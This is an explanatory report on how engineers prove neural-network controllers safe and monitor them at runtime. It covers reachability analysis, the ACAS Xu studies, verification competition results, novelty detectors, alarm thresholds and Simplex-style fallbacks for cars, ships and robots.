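A search can show that a failing combination exists, but if it finds nothing, there may still be one. A proof would rule this out by showing that the closed loop never enters an unsafe state from any starting state in a given set, under any disturbance within given bounds.

Proofs are well suited to rare combinations of inputs because engineers state only the range of each input and don't have to list the combinations. For example, a proof that covers a freighter at any loading, at any speed and in any wind up to a gale also covers the freighter when it is empty and slow with a gale astern, even if nobody thought of that case.

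### Carrying ranges through a network

The faulty autopilot from the third section shows how such a proof works. When the heading error e and the turn rate r are both between 0 and 1, it is equivalent to a network with two hidden units, a and b:

a = max(0, e + r)

b = max(0, e + r - 1.5)

rudder = a - 8b

The requirement is that the command must never be negative for these inputs, since a negative command would turn the ship further off course.

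Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Here e + r lies between 0 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 0.5. Combining the lowest a with the highest b gives a lower bound of -4 for the command, and combining the highest a with the lowest b gives an upper bound of 2. The network's actual commands range only from -2 to 1.5.

The calculated range is too wide because the method treats a and b as unrelated, although b can only be 0.5 when a is 2. Evans and Armellin (2026) call this the dependency problem in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*. For example, if the method subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself, it gives a range of -1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

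The calculated range always contains the true one, so an acceptable result is a proof. An unacceptable result settles nothing, and the next step is to split the inputs into smaller pieces and try again:

| e and r | a | b | Command | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| One 0 to 0.5, the other 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Both 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | -3 to 2 | No |

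Splitting the square once proves that the command is never negative in three quarters of it. Two more rounds of splitting cut the unproved share from 25% to 19% and then to 9%. This share can never fall below 4%, because the command is negative in 4% of the square. At the corner where e and r are both 1, the command is -2, which confirms the fault.

Splitting quickly becomes expensive. Halving two inputs makes four pieces, but halving twelve makes 4,096.

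### From one decision to a whole run

To prove that a whole run is safe, a tool has to track the plant as well as the network. From the set of possible states, it computes the commands the network could give. It then applies the plant's equations to those states and commands to find the possible next states, and repeats. The reachable set is all the states the loop can get to. If an over-estimate of that set contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe for the number of steps computed.

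In the fourth section's example plant, next x = 1.2x + u, and recovery is impossible once x passes 2.5 in either direction. Suppose a network has learned the rule u = -x, up to the actuator's limit of 0.5. If x starts between -0.4 and 0.4, it shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. Simple interval arithmetic misses this because it treats x and u as unrelated:

| Step | Largest actual x | Largest x by interval arithmetic |
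|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 3.34 |

After four steps the calculation can't rule out loss of control, although the real x is almost zero. Each step makes a small range 2.2 times as wide, so keeping the same precision over ten steps takes about 2,700 times as many pieces. With two state variables that behave this way, it takes about seven million times as many.

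Over-estimation also builds up through the wrapping effect. The ranges of several state variables form a box. If a ship's heading error and turn rate always rise together, its real states lie along a diagonal line, but the box around that line also contains states the ship can't reach. The next step is calculated from the whole box, and the new box drawn around the result can add more unreachable states.

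Modern tools therefore track formulas as well as ranges. A tool that tracks the formula u = -x calculates that the next x is 0.2x, with no over-estimate. It has to approximate only where a unit switches on or off, or where the plant's equations are nonlinear.

Sometimes engineers can prove that no failing combination exists without tracing the plant step by step. In the example, if x starts below 2.5, it gets closer to zero at every step, so it never reaches 2.5. Engineers call a quantity used this way a Lyapunov function if it shows that the plant settles, or a barrier function if it shows that the plant stays within bounds. Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe finding one for a large network as an active research challenge in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*.

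No method can settle every case. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a plant that only feeds the network's output back as the next state. In such a loop, a network with three inputs and six hidden layers can simulate a simple computer, and no procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop. The result applies to runs of unlimited length. Most tools check a fixed number of steps, and they sometimes return "unknown".

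### ACAS Xu

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The advice originally came from tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 networks, totalling about 3 megabytes, to imitate them.

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver for proving statements about such networks. A statement pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the output, for example that the network never advises carrying on when another aircraft is close ahead. Each network has 300 hidden units like a and b above, called ReLUs. Once we know which units are at zero, the rest is linear algebra. But there are 2^300 possible patterns, a number with 91 digits, so a solver has to rule out huge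 groups of them at once. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

These proofs cover single decisions, but a network can meet its specification at every decision and still be part of an unsafe control loop. For example, even if a proof correctly showed that a network outputs exactly -1.5y, the delayed plant in the fifth section would be unstable under that command.

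Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) used two techniques to analyse the whole ACAS Xu loop in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Validated simulation calculates a box that contains every possible path of the two aircraft, including between the controller's readings. Abstract interpretation carries that box through the network to find which of the five advisories are possible. With five possible advisories at each of 20 decisions, there are about 95 trillion sequences, so whenever there were more than five boxes, they merged the closest ones that shared an advisory. Merging keeps the calculation manageable but makes the boxes bigger.

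The researchers tested a case in which the other aircraft appeared 8,000 feet away, at the same altitude, and held its course and speed. They divided its possible positions and headings into 198,764 pieces, and split the difficult ones further. After 12 days on a 24-core computer, they had proved that for 90.3% of the starting states, the two aircraft would stay at least 500 feet apart.

The proof did not cover the remaining 9.7%, probably mostly because the boxes grew too large, but some of these cases may contain real collisions. It covered only about 75% of the states in which the other aircraft approached from the left or right, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere.

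### What the tools can handle

Methods for proving properties of networks on their own have improved a lot. Fink and colleagues report proofs for networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs. Eight teams took part in the latest annual contest for such tools, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

Closed loops are much harder. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 problems. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and no plant had more than 12 state variables. These are some of the results:

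| Machine | State variables | Hidden neurons | Simulated time | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 100 | 5 seconds | 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Simple steered vehicle | 4 | 500 | 10 seconds | 7 to 11 seconds |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 192 | 5 seconds | 33 seconds or 58 minutes; one tool failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 seconds | Two tools tried and both failed |

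Even the successful proofs cover narrow conditions. In the car problem, each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second, and the proof covers only the five seconds after the car in front brakes. The tool that failed on the quadrotor succeeded when the range of each of six starting values was reduced to a hundredth of its original size, which leaves one trillionth of the original volume of starting conditions.

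The number of neurons in a controller isn't a good guide to how hard it is to verify. The docking problem has a fairly simple plant, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft, and Sasaki and colleagues blame that curved limit for the failures. Training also affects the difficulty. On a robot navigation task, one tool took nearly seven minutes to prove an ordinarily trained network safe, but two seconds for a network trained on whole sets of inputs. In the past year, one tool became much faster, but the list of solved problems hardly changed.

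The ship controllers in the first section, with ten and 256 hidden neurons, are well within these sizes, but a driving network that takes in camera images is far beyond them.

The competition also included VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that uses nine networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft started about 130 feet above another and had to stay at least 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. The tools proved that it would keep this separation when it was sinking at 19.5 feet per second. At 22.5 feet per second, the result depended on how the pilot responded to the advice, and at 25.5 and 28.5 the tools found violations whichever way the pilot responded.

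These violations are weaker evidence against the controller than they may seem. According to the problem's equations, an aircraft sinking at 28.5 feet per second would break the requirement within two seconds even if it immediately began the strongest permitted climb. The two aircraft would also still be at least 15 seconds from meeting, so a violation doesn't mean a collision. The case at 22.5 feet per second is more informative because an immediate strong climb would have met the requirement.

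### The case against random simulation

Engineers usually test spacecraft controllers by simulating many flights from random starting states. Evans and Armellin consider this unsuitable for verifying safety, because it checks only individual states and a network may fail on a state between them. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), a project page on the same method, makes the same argument.

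Random simulation cannot prove that no starting state fails, but it can estimate what share of them do. If 10,000 random runs finish without a failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of starting states fail, wherever the failing states lie. A proof that covers only some starting states gives no such bound for the rest.

They instead express the outcome of a flight as a polynomial in the starting error. They convert it to a range only at the end, which avoids adding a new over-estimate at every step. The polynomial is accurate only near its centre, so their program splits the region wherever the estimated error is too large. With the fourth-order polynomials they used, halving a piece cuts the error bound to 1/32 of its previous value.

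The first controller they assessed has 160 hidden neurons and steers a spacecraft to meet another. The craft's starting position could be off by up to 55 metres in one direction and 150 in the other. They assessed 92.2% of this range of starting positions as safe, meaning the craft would come within roughly 5 metres of its target at almost no relative speed. The second controller has 320 hidden neurons and flies a craft from Earth to Mars in about three years. If the craft's position was even slightly off in either of two directions, they could no longer rule out that it would arrive too fast. They suggest one could call this controller inadequate.

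Evans and Armellin estimate each polynomial's remaining error by extrapolating from its known terms. The estimate is probably accurate, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error, so ESA's phrase "validated safety certificate" is too strong. The assessment also relies partly on sampling, because Evans and Armellin took the limit on arrival speed from 10,000 random simulated flights and added 10%.

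### The smallest error that can cause a failure

A proof can also show how much sensor error a controller tolerates. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to calculate the smallest error that can lead to a violation from a given starting state.

At each decision, a verification tool finds the smallest error that would make the network choose each available action. The search builds a tree of possible runs and always extends the branch whose largest required error is smallest. Suppose one unsafe run requires errors of 0.2% and then 0.9%, and another requires 0.4% twice. The search completes the second run before the first. If it finds no other unsafe run before that one, no sequence of errors below 0.4% can cause a violation from that starting point.

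The smallest harmful sensor error found was 0.63% of the sensors' range for ACAS Xu, 7.1% for a formation-flying task, and 1.6% for a cart balancing a pole from one particular starting state. In the cart task, two earlier methods that search for harmful errors without a proof found none smaller than 13%, which would have made the controller seem eight times as robust as it was. A third found one at 1.65%.

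Every unsafe run resulted from errors at more than one step. Most of the ACAS Xu runs became unsafe only with errors at more than three quarters of the steps, so errors this small had to persist to do harm.

The guarantee applies to one starting state and, in some of the tests, to only 15 or 30 steps. It also requires a controller that chooses from a short list of actions, so it doesn't cover one that can order any rudder angle. Krish and colleagues had to sample starting states to compare them, and their optimiser usually settled on a state that gave 0.65% and missed the one that gave 0.63%.

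### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to the system described by the equations, which may differ from the real one. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a network would bring a pendulum into the required range of angles, and the fourth showed that it wouldn't. All four analyzed the same network and pendulum, but the fourth modeled the network as adjusting its command continuously, while the others modeled it as adjusting 20 times a second.

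The bounds on disturbances are just as important. In the seventh section, two squalls and a gust could push the example plant into a state from which it can't recover. To prove that this plant never fails, engineers would have to assume that gusts and squalls don't come so close together, and the proof would then not cover the sequence that causes the failure.

Somebody also has to write the requirement as a formula. Fink and colleagues give the example that a temperature must never go above 60°C, which is easy to formalise. Even so, they report that misunderstandings are common because control engineers, safety engineers and proof specialists use different terms.

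For a camera, nobody knows how to write a formula on the pixels that covers all images of pedestrians and no others. A pedestrian may be near or far, half hidden, in a raincoat or pushing a bicycle. Developers have only example pictures, which Clavière and colleagues describe as a pointwise specification. Tools can prove that a network gives the same answer when every pixel of one picture changes slightly. Such a proof helps against stray specks and sensor noise, but it doesn't cover a different pedestrian or the same one at dusk.

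A proof about the later stages of a driving system has to assume that perception works. Uber's braking software might have been proved correct under that assumption and still have failed to prevent the Tempe crash.

### Do partial proofs help?

Supporters of these methods answer that an incomplete proof still reduces the region that needs testing. In the ACAS Xu study, for example, 9.7% of the starting states remained unproved. A million random runs without a failure would put the share of all starting states that fail below about 3 in a million if the runs were drawn from every state, and below about 0.3 in a million if they were drawn only from the unproved ones.

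A tenfold gain is useful but small compared with the billion-hour targets in the sixth section. A thousandfold gain would require a proof for 99.9% of the states. The share of states covered can also be misleading, because real encounters don't occur equally often across the region. If most encounters involved aircraft crossing from the side, where the proof covered only 75% of the states, the gain would be closer to fourfold.

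Partial proofs work best when the controlled system has few state variables, its equations are reliable and the states the proof doesn't cover are close together. Heading control in open water is a promising case, but driving in traffic is not, because the system then includes the behaviour of other road users.

When a system relies on a camera, engineers can still use a proof for the steering part. For the runway-steering aircraft in the seventh section, they could try to prove that it stays on the runway as long as the camera network's estimate of its position is off by less than a certain number of metres. Testers would then only have to measure how often the error exceeds that limit. They would still need pictures taken in the afternoon to see how the wing's shadow affects the error.

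## Can a monitor notice the rare case in time, and what should then take over?

Engineers who can't prove that a controller is safe can still watch it while it runs. A runtime monitor is a separate program that reads the controller's inputs, its outputs or the state of the vehicle or ship, and raises an alarm when they look dangerous. The alarm helps only if it comes early enough for something safer to take over, usually a simpler and better understood fallback controller.

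### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop considered inputs that differ a lot from the training data an important source of errors. He devised a score for how novel an input is, compared that score with the reliability of the network's output, and tested it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

A density score, the most direct measure of novelty, estimates how common inputs like the current one were in the training data. It can catch a rare combination only if it scores all the inputs together.

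Suppose a ship's controller reads the engine speed x and the ship's speed y, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One day the engine speed is 1.5 above average while the ship's speed is 1.5 below. About 13% of readings of either input are at least that far from average, so an alarm that checks them separately stays silent. A joint score takes the correlation into account:

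D² = (x² - 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

| Engine speed | Ship's speed | D² | Training readings at least this unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +1.5 | 2.4 | 31% |
| +1.5 | -1.5 | 45 | 1 in 6 billion |

The last column assumes that the readings follow a bell curve. Each input is equally far from its average in both rows, so checking each input separately can't distinguish the rows.

Joint scores also react to harmless coincidences. In the first section's example of twenty independent conditions, an alarm that went off whenever three or more held at once would sound about every 17 minutes.

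Density is also very hard to estimate for a camera image, which contains millions of numbers. Monitors therefore often score a shorter summary computed by the driving network, but that summary may have lost the unusual detail. No novelty score can reliably catch a failure on an input that looks ordinary, such as a lidar scan with one stray point.

### Disagreement and reconstruction

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. For example, three versions of the faulty autopilot from the third section, which multiply the idle unit's output by -8, 0 and 3, give the same rudder command on every training example. When the heading error and turn rate are both 0.95, their commands are -1.3, 1.9 and 3.1. The monitor doesn't need the correct command to detect this difference.

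This method misses any fault that all the networks share. If they have all learned to brake only when the brake light is on, as in de Haan and colleagues' example, their outputs will agree even as the car drives into a pedestrian. Running several large networks at once also takes a lot of computing power.

A controller's outputs can vary widely even when nothing is wrong. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) studied robot controllers that can produce several different actions for the same input. If half of a robot's sampled actions pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their variance is large even though either choice would work. Römer and colleagues therefore measured entropy, which is low when the actions form a few tight groups and high when they are scattered.

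Reconstruction error is a third kind of score. It comes from an autoencoder, a network trained on ordinary data to compress each input to a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them. A large error suggests an unfamiliar input. In the ship example, an autoencoder that keeps only one number could store the average of x and y and use it for both. It would rebuild (1.5, 1.5) perfectly but turn (1.5, -1.5) into (0, 0). However, it would also rebuild (10, 10) perfectly, even though no readings in the training data were close to it.

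Römer and colleagues use a related method called random network distillation. They give one network fixed random weights and train another to match its outputs on data from successful runs. The two networks' outputs usually differ on data unlike anything in those runs.

### Where to set the threshold

Whichever score a monitor uses, engineers have to choose the threshold above which the alarm sounds. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the highest of these as the threshold. A twentieth successful run under the same conditions is no more likely than any of the others to have the highest peak, so its chance of causing a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

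The 5% is an average over all possible sets of 19 runs. For any one set, there is about a 14% chance that the threshold will cause false alarms in more than 10% of successful runs. To get down to one false alarm in 10,000 runs, this method requires 9,999 successful runs.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, and Römer and colleagues note that a limit on missed failures would require data from failed runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) adds that the guarantee assumes new runs are statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones. A ship on a new route, where unfamiliar combinations of inputs are most likely, doesn't meet that assumption.

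### What recent detectors achieve

Römer and colleagues tested their detector, FIPER, on five robot tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They caused failures by changing things like the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. FIPER gives one warning for unfamiliar observations and another for scattered actions. They tried sounding the alarm when both warnings were on and when either was:

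| Alarm requires | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Simple, varying over the run | 91% | 35% |
| Both warnings | Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 16% |
| Either warning | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either warning | Simple, varying over the run | 100% | 95% |

They prefer the version in the first row, which gave its correct alarms about 30% of the way through the longest permitted run. But the conformal guarantee doesn't cover its threshold. Even the conformal threshold in the second row flagged 16% of successful runs, although they had set it for false alarm rates between 1% and 10%. The likely reason is that the test runs included changed objects and the calibration runs didn't. They also chose the detector's settings using results from these same five tasks, so it would probably perform worse on a new task.

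Some monitors detect failures only as they occur, such as Sentinel, which is described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). That may be enough for a robot that has dropped a block, but not for a car. Detection time alone is also a poor measure of a monitor. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a useless detector, one that instantly raises an alarm on every run, has an excellent detection time.

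In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for cars that reads the driving network's internal descriptions of other road users, the road and the network's own plan. The monitor multiplies the numbers in these descriptions by learned weights and combines the results into one risk score. They tested it in simulation on three driving networks, and the failures included collisions, running red lights and leaving the route.

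The monitor's alarm threshold was set so that at most 5% of safe frames caused an alarm. For the three driving networks, the monitor gave some warning in the last two seconds before 50%, 73% and 71% of failures. For the failures it caught, the warning time averaged about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds.

Those figures are less impressive than they seem. The simulator produces 20 frames a second, so the two seconds before a failure contain 40 chances for an alarm. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5% of frames would raise at least one in that window before 87% of failures.

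The share of dangerous frames flagged is better evidence that the monitor detects something real. The monitor flagged 30%, 44% and 56% of these frames for the three networks, whereas random alarms would flag 5%. It also kept much of its ability on new routes. With the original thresholds, its false alarm rate there ranged from 2.7% to 6.4% of frames.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, report longer warnings for Baidu's Apollo software in simulation. Their monitor reads the messages that pass between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control programs, so it can detect conflicts between messages that each look normal alone. They also searched for situations the monitor misjudged and retrained it on those. The median warning time was 4.2 seconds in one set of traffic scenarios and 2.8 in another, again with false alarms in 5% of safe frames. Such a high rate may inflate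 the warning times, because a false alarm that happens to come shortly before a crash can count as a warning.

In Tempe, Uber's car would have had to start braking about two seconds before impact to avoid hitting Elaine Herzberg. A warning 2.8 seconds before impact would have been early enough, but one at 1.5 seconds would only have reduced the speed of the collision.

### 36,000 false alarms for each true one

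Suppose a monitor checks a ship's controller ten times a second and gives a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. It makes 36,000 checks and gives 3.6 false alarms an hour. If real danger comes once in 10,000 hours and the monitor always detects it, there are 36,000 false alarms for each true one.

Better detection of real danger can't improve this ratio, because the monitor already detects all of it. To produce only one false alarm for each true one, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only one of every 360 million checks. A false alarm rate of 5% at 20 frames a second, as in the driving experiments, means 3,600 falsely flagged frames an hour.

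False alarms usually come in bursts, because whatever triggers them tends to last. If each burst contains ten alarms, the crew handles about one burst every three hours instead of 3.6 separate alarms an hour. There are still 3,600 bursts for each real danger.

Engineers can also require several alarms in a row before the system responds. Requiring three would practically eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but if each one has a 50% chance of continuing into the next check, it only cuts them by a factor of four. It also delays the response to real danger. To reduce false alarms, Römer and colleagues add up their scores over a short stretch of recent steps. They found that relying on a single step made the monitor flag most of the successful runs.

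The number of false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what it does in response. A car can slow down slightly several times an hour without much harm, but it can't brake hard that often. Uber tried to avoid braking hard for false alarms by adding a one-second pause before emergency braking.

### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture avoids judging whether an input is strange. Sha and colleagues introduced it in the 1990s so that engineers could safely try out complicated new controllers on critical systems. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple fallback controller that somebody has. At each time step:

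1. The learned controller calculates an action.
2. A decision program predicts the plant's next state if the plant carries out that action.
3. If the fallback controller could still recover from the predicted state, the action goes to the actuators.
4. If it couldn't, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

The example plant in the fourth section follows next x = 1.2x + u. Its actuator limit is 0.5, and recovery is impossible when x is above 2.5. If the learned controller wrongly outputs +0.5 at x = 1.0, the predicted state is 1.7, and the decision program allows the action because the fallback can still recover from there. At x = 1.8, the same output gives a predicted state of 2.66, which is above 2.5, so the fallback takes over and applies -0.5. The decision program makes the same check whether the error comes from a rare combination of inputs, a software bug or a deliberate attack.

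In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) give an example with a small simulated rover. The fallback controller brakes as hard as it can, so the braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the maximum deceleration. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. They add a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another centimetre for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. At half that speed, the limit is 0.26 metres.

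Disturbances shrink the recoverable region. If wind can push the example plant by up to 0.3 in either direction at every step, the fallback can guarantee recovery only while x is below 1.0. If the wind can push by 0.45, the fallback can't guarantee recovery from any state. Engineers then need a stronger actuator or must assume that such gusts don't keep coming.

A decision program that predicts too few steps ahead will switch to the fallback too late. In a driving simulation, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that predictions of one or two steps often triggered the fallback but still failed to keep the trip achievable. The share of false rejections on runs without faults rose from 1% with a one-step prediction to 11% with six steps, then fell to 2% with eight.

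Simplex has also worked on real machines. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used it on a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm and on a wheeled rover. For the pendulum, they calculated an instability index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can definitely recover. When a push made the learned controller drive the pendulum towards instability, the fallback took over and returned it to balance.

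They left out the step that predicts the next state because the computer had too little time for it. One bad command could therefore have put the pendulum in a state it couldn't recover from before the monitor reacted. This never happened in their experiments, probably because their estimate of the recoverable region was very cautious.

The rover had three safety zones in front of it. An obstacle in the outer zone limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second, and one in the inner zone stopped it. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The monitor and fallback used only lidar, while the learned controller also had a camera. The monitor and fallback ran in a separate, isolated part of the computer, so a crash or break-in on the learned controller's side couldn't disable them.

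### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control until a person switches the learned controller back on. That is safe, but a simple fallback may never finish the journey. If control returns automatically as soon as the danger is over, the learned controller may immediately repeat the same mistake, and control may keep switching between the two.

Phan and colleagues offer two rules for returning control to the learned controller. One is to simulate it for several steps and return control only if it wouldn't trigger another switch in that time. The other is to wait until the plant is well inside the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues used a rule of this kind for their pendulum, returning control only once the instability index fell below 0.1.

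Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture also retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in control. The network keeps calculating actions, but they don't reach the controlled system. A simulation shows what each action would have done, and actions the system couldn't have recovered from get a large penalty.

To test this, Phan and colleagues started the rover from 10,000 random positions among 12 fixed obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of the runs and was in charge for about 71,000 steps, each of which allowed one round of retraining. They then ran different versions of the network without a fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions:

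| Retraining steps | Runs that became unrecoverable | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Retraining for these 71,000 steps helped more than another three million steps of the original training, probably because it focused on situations where the network had just gone wrong.

They also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. When they deliberately undertrained its network, all 1,000 test runs became unrecoverable, but after 61 updates none did. The fallback could only switch off the insulin pump and could not take back a dose already given, so the decision program had to act before an overdose.

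These results are impressive, but eight unrecoverable runs in 1,000 is far too many for a real vehicle without a fallback. The obstacles were also in the same places in training and testing. The claim that the architecture never lets the plant become unsafe depends on accurate simulation equations and on both controllers having access to the full state.

A controller trained behind a safety system can come to depend on it if the controller never learns what its own mistakes would have caused. In one version of another experiment by Phan and colleagues, with a simulated pendulum, the fallback's action replaced every unrecoverable one, and the network learned only from the replacements. When they later tested the network without this protection, it produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. A network penalized for its own unrecoverable actions produced none.

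### Changing an action as little as possible

Simplex replaces the learned controller's action completely. A safety filter instead finds the action closest to the controller's that meets a safety condition. A common condition uses a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter allows an action only if h won't shrink too quickly.

In the example plant with no wind, take h = 2.5 - x for positive x. Suppose each step may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance to the boundary:

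h(next x) ≥ 0.8 × h(x)

Substituting the plant's equation gives u ≤ 0.5 - 0.4x. If the network keeps wrongly calculating +0.5, the two methods respond like this:

| x | Simplex applies | Filter applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| 1.8 | -0.5 | -0.22 |
| 2.4 | -0.5 | -0.46 |

The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. It never requires more than the actuator can deliver, since even at x = 2.5 it requires only -0.5. With several actuators, a program finds the allowed combination of commands that has the smallest squared difference from the network's commands. The rules that Hè and colleagues added to their computer-network controllers similarly adjust the action only in risky states.

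A safety filter's guarantee depends on how accurate its safety condition and the plant's equations are. Phan and colleagues note that one such filter has no formal guarantee because it estimates its safety condition from data.

A filter can also keep a badly mistaken network in charge for a long time. If the network always calculates +0.5, x approaches 2.5 without reaching it, and a small gust could push the plant over the boundary. Engineers can leave a margin for wind, but they may also want an alarm when the filter has been making large corrections for several seconds.

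Simplex and filters both need accurate information about the vehicle and its surroundings. While Uber's software treated Herzberg as a stationary object outside the car's lane, a filter using that description would not have intervened. Giving the monitor separate sensors, like the lidar on Nesti and colleagues' rover, reduces this risk if those sensors don't fail in the same conditions as the main ones.

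### A safer controller in a more dangerous car

A monitor that works well with one version of a controller may work badly with the next. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) saved a simulated car's learned controller at five points in its training. They tested each version on 2,400 trips with different routes and amounts of traffic. A separate monitor used lidar and ordinary code, and braked when it calculated that a collision was coming.

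They called the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented its coverage. The crash rate of the whole car is then:

crash rate = controller's crash rate × (1 - coverage)

With twice the normal number of other vehicles, the second and fifth versions compared like this:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Monitor's coverage | 75% | 60% |
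| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor, but 18% more with it. It would have been at least as safe overall if the monitor had still prevented about two thirds of its crashes. The same pattern occurred at all four traffic levels, although the increase was only about 4% in normal traffic.

Training seems to have added some dangerous behaviour as well as removing some. The crash rate with the monitor on rose, so crashes the monitor couldn't prevent must have become more frequent per kilometre. If training had only removed mistakes the monitor could catch, the monitor's coverage would have fallen, but the crash rate with it on would not have risen.

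Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that this can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their cars crashed far more often than real cars would, and they studied only one series of versions. The monitor still made every version safer, partly because it couldn't cause accidents in the experiment. They replayed each recorded trip and switched on emergency braking only in the last two seconds before a crash. In real traffic, hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. This monitor checked for danger ten times a second and gave false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of those checks, or 144 to 360 times an hour.

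This result means that a developer has to test the controller and monitor together after every retraining, which brings back the long tests that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. Measuring the monitor's coverage once and multiplying it by the crash rate of each new controller would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over the traffic levels.

### Is stopping safe?

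For a small rover in a corridor, the fallback can simply brake. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 64 metres and just over four seconds to stop. It is then stationary in a live traffic lane, where another vehicle may hit it. Pulling over avoids this, but the car must be able to detect what is around it, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

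A fallback that works for one car can fail when many cars in a fleet need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights over a large area, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, blocking other vehicles. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that the replies came late.

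Suppose a company has 300 cars, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and a request takes one minute to answer. On average, answering the requests takes half of one person's time. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the company needs 30 people straight away. A company that staffs for the average will have far too few people, because the power cut affects all the cars at once.

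Stopping each car was probably the right choice if nobody could confirm it was safe to continue. But a row of stopped cars can block a fire engine, and a test of one car wouldn't reveal that danger. A better fallback might let the cars cross slowly by a simple rule, or send them out of the affected area before they need help.

A large ship can't stop quickly. One moving at 7.5 metres per second that can slow by only 0.02 metres per second each second needs more than six minutes and 1.4 kilometres to stop. Its rudder loses much of its effect as it slows, and once stopped it drifts with the wind and current, so stopping in a narrow channel may cause the grounding it was meant to prevent. The conventional autopilot from the first section is often a better fallback, if the crew has tuned it for the ship's present load and the course ahead is clear.

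An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its fallback controller must be able to hold it steady throughout the flight, including after a fault. A fallback that someone must remember to select, such as the X-15's manual control without the self-adjusting system, may not be available in the emergency it was designed for.

### Handing over to a person

The last resort is usually a human driver, pilot or ship's officer. In driving-simulator experiments, people typically take a few seconds to get back to the wheel after an alarm, and some take more than ten. They take longer if they have been looking at a phone or holding something. Once their hands are on the wheel, they still have to work out what is happening.

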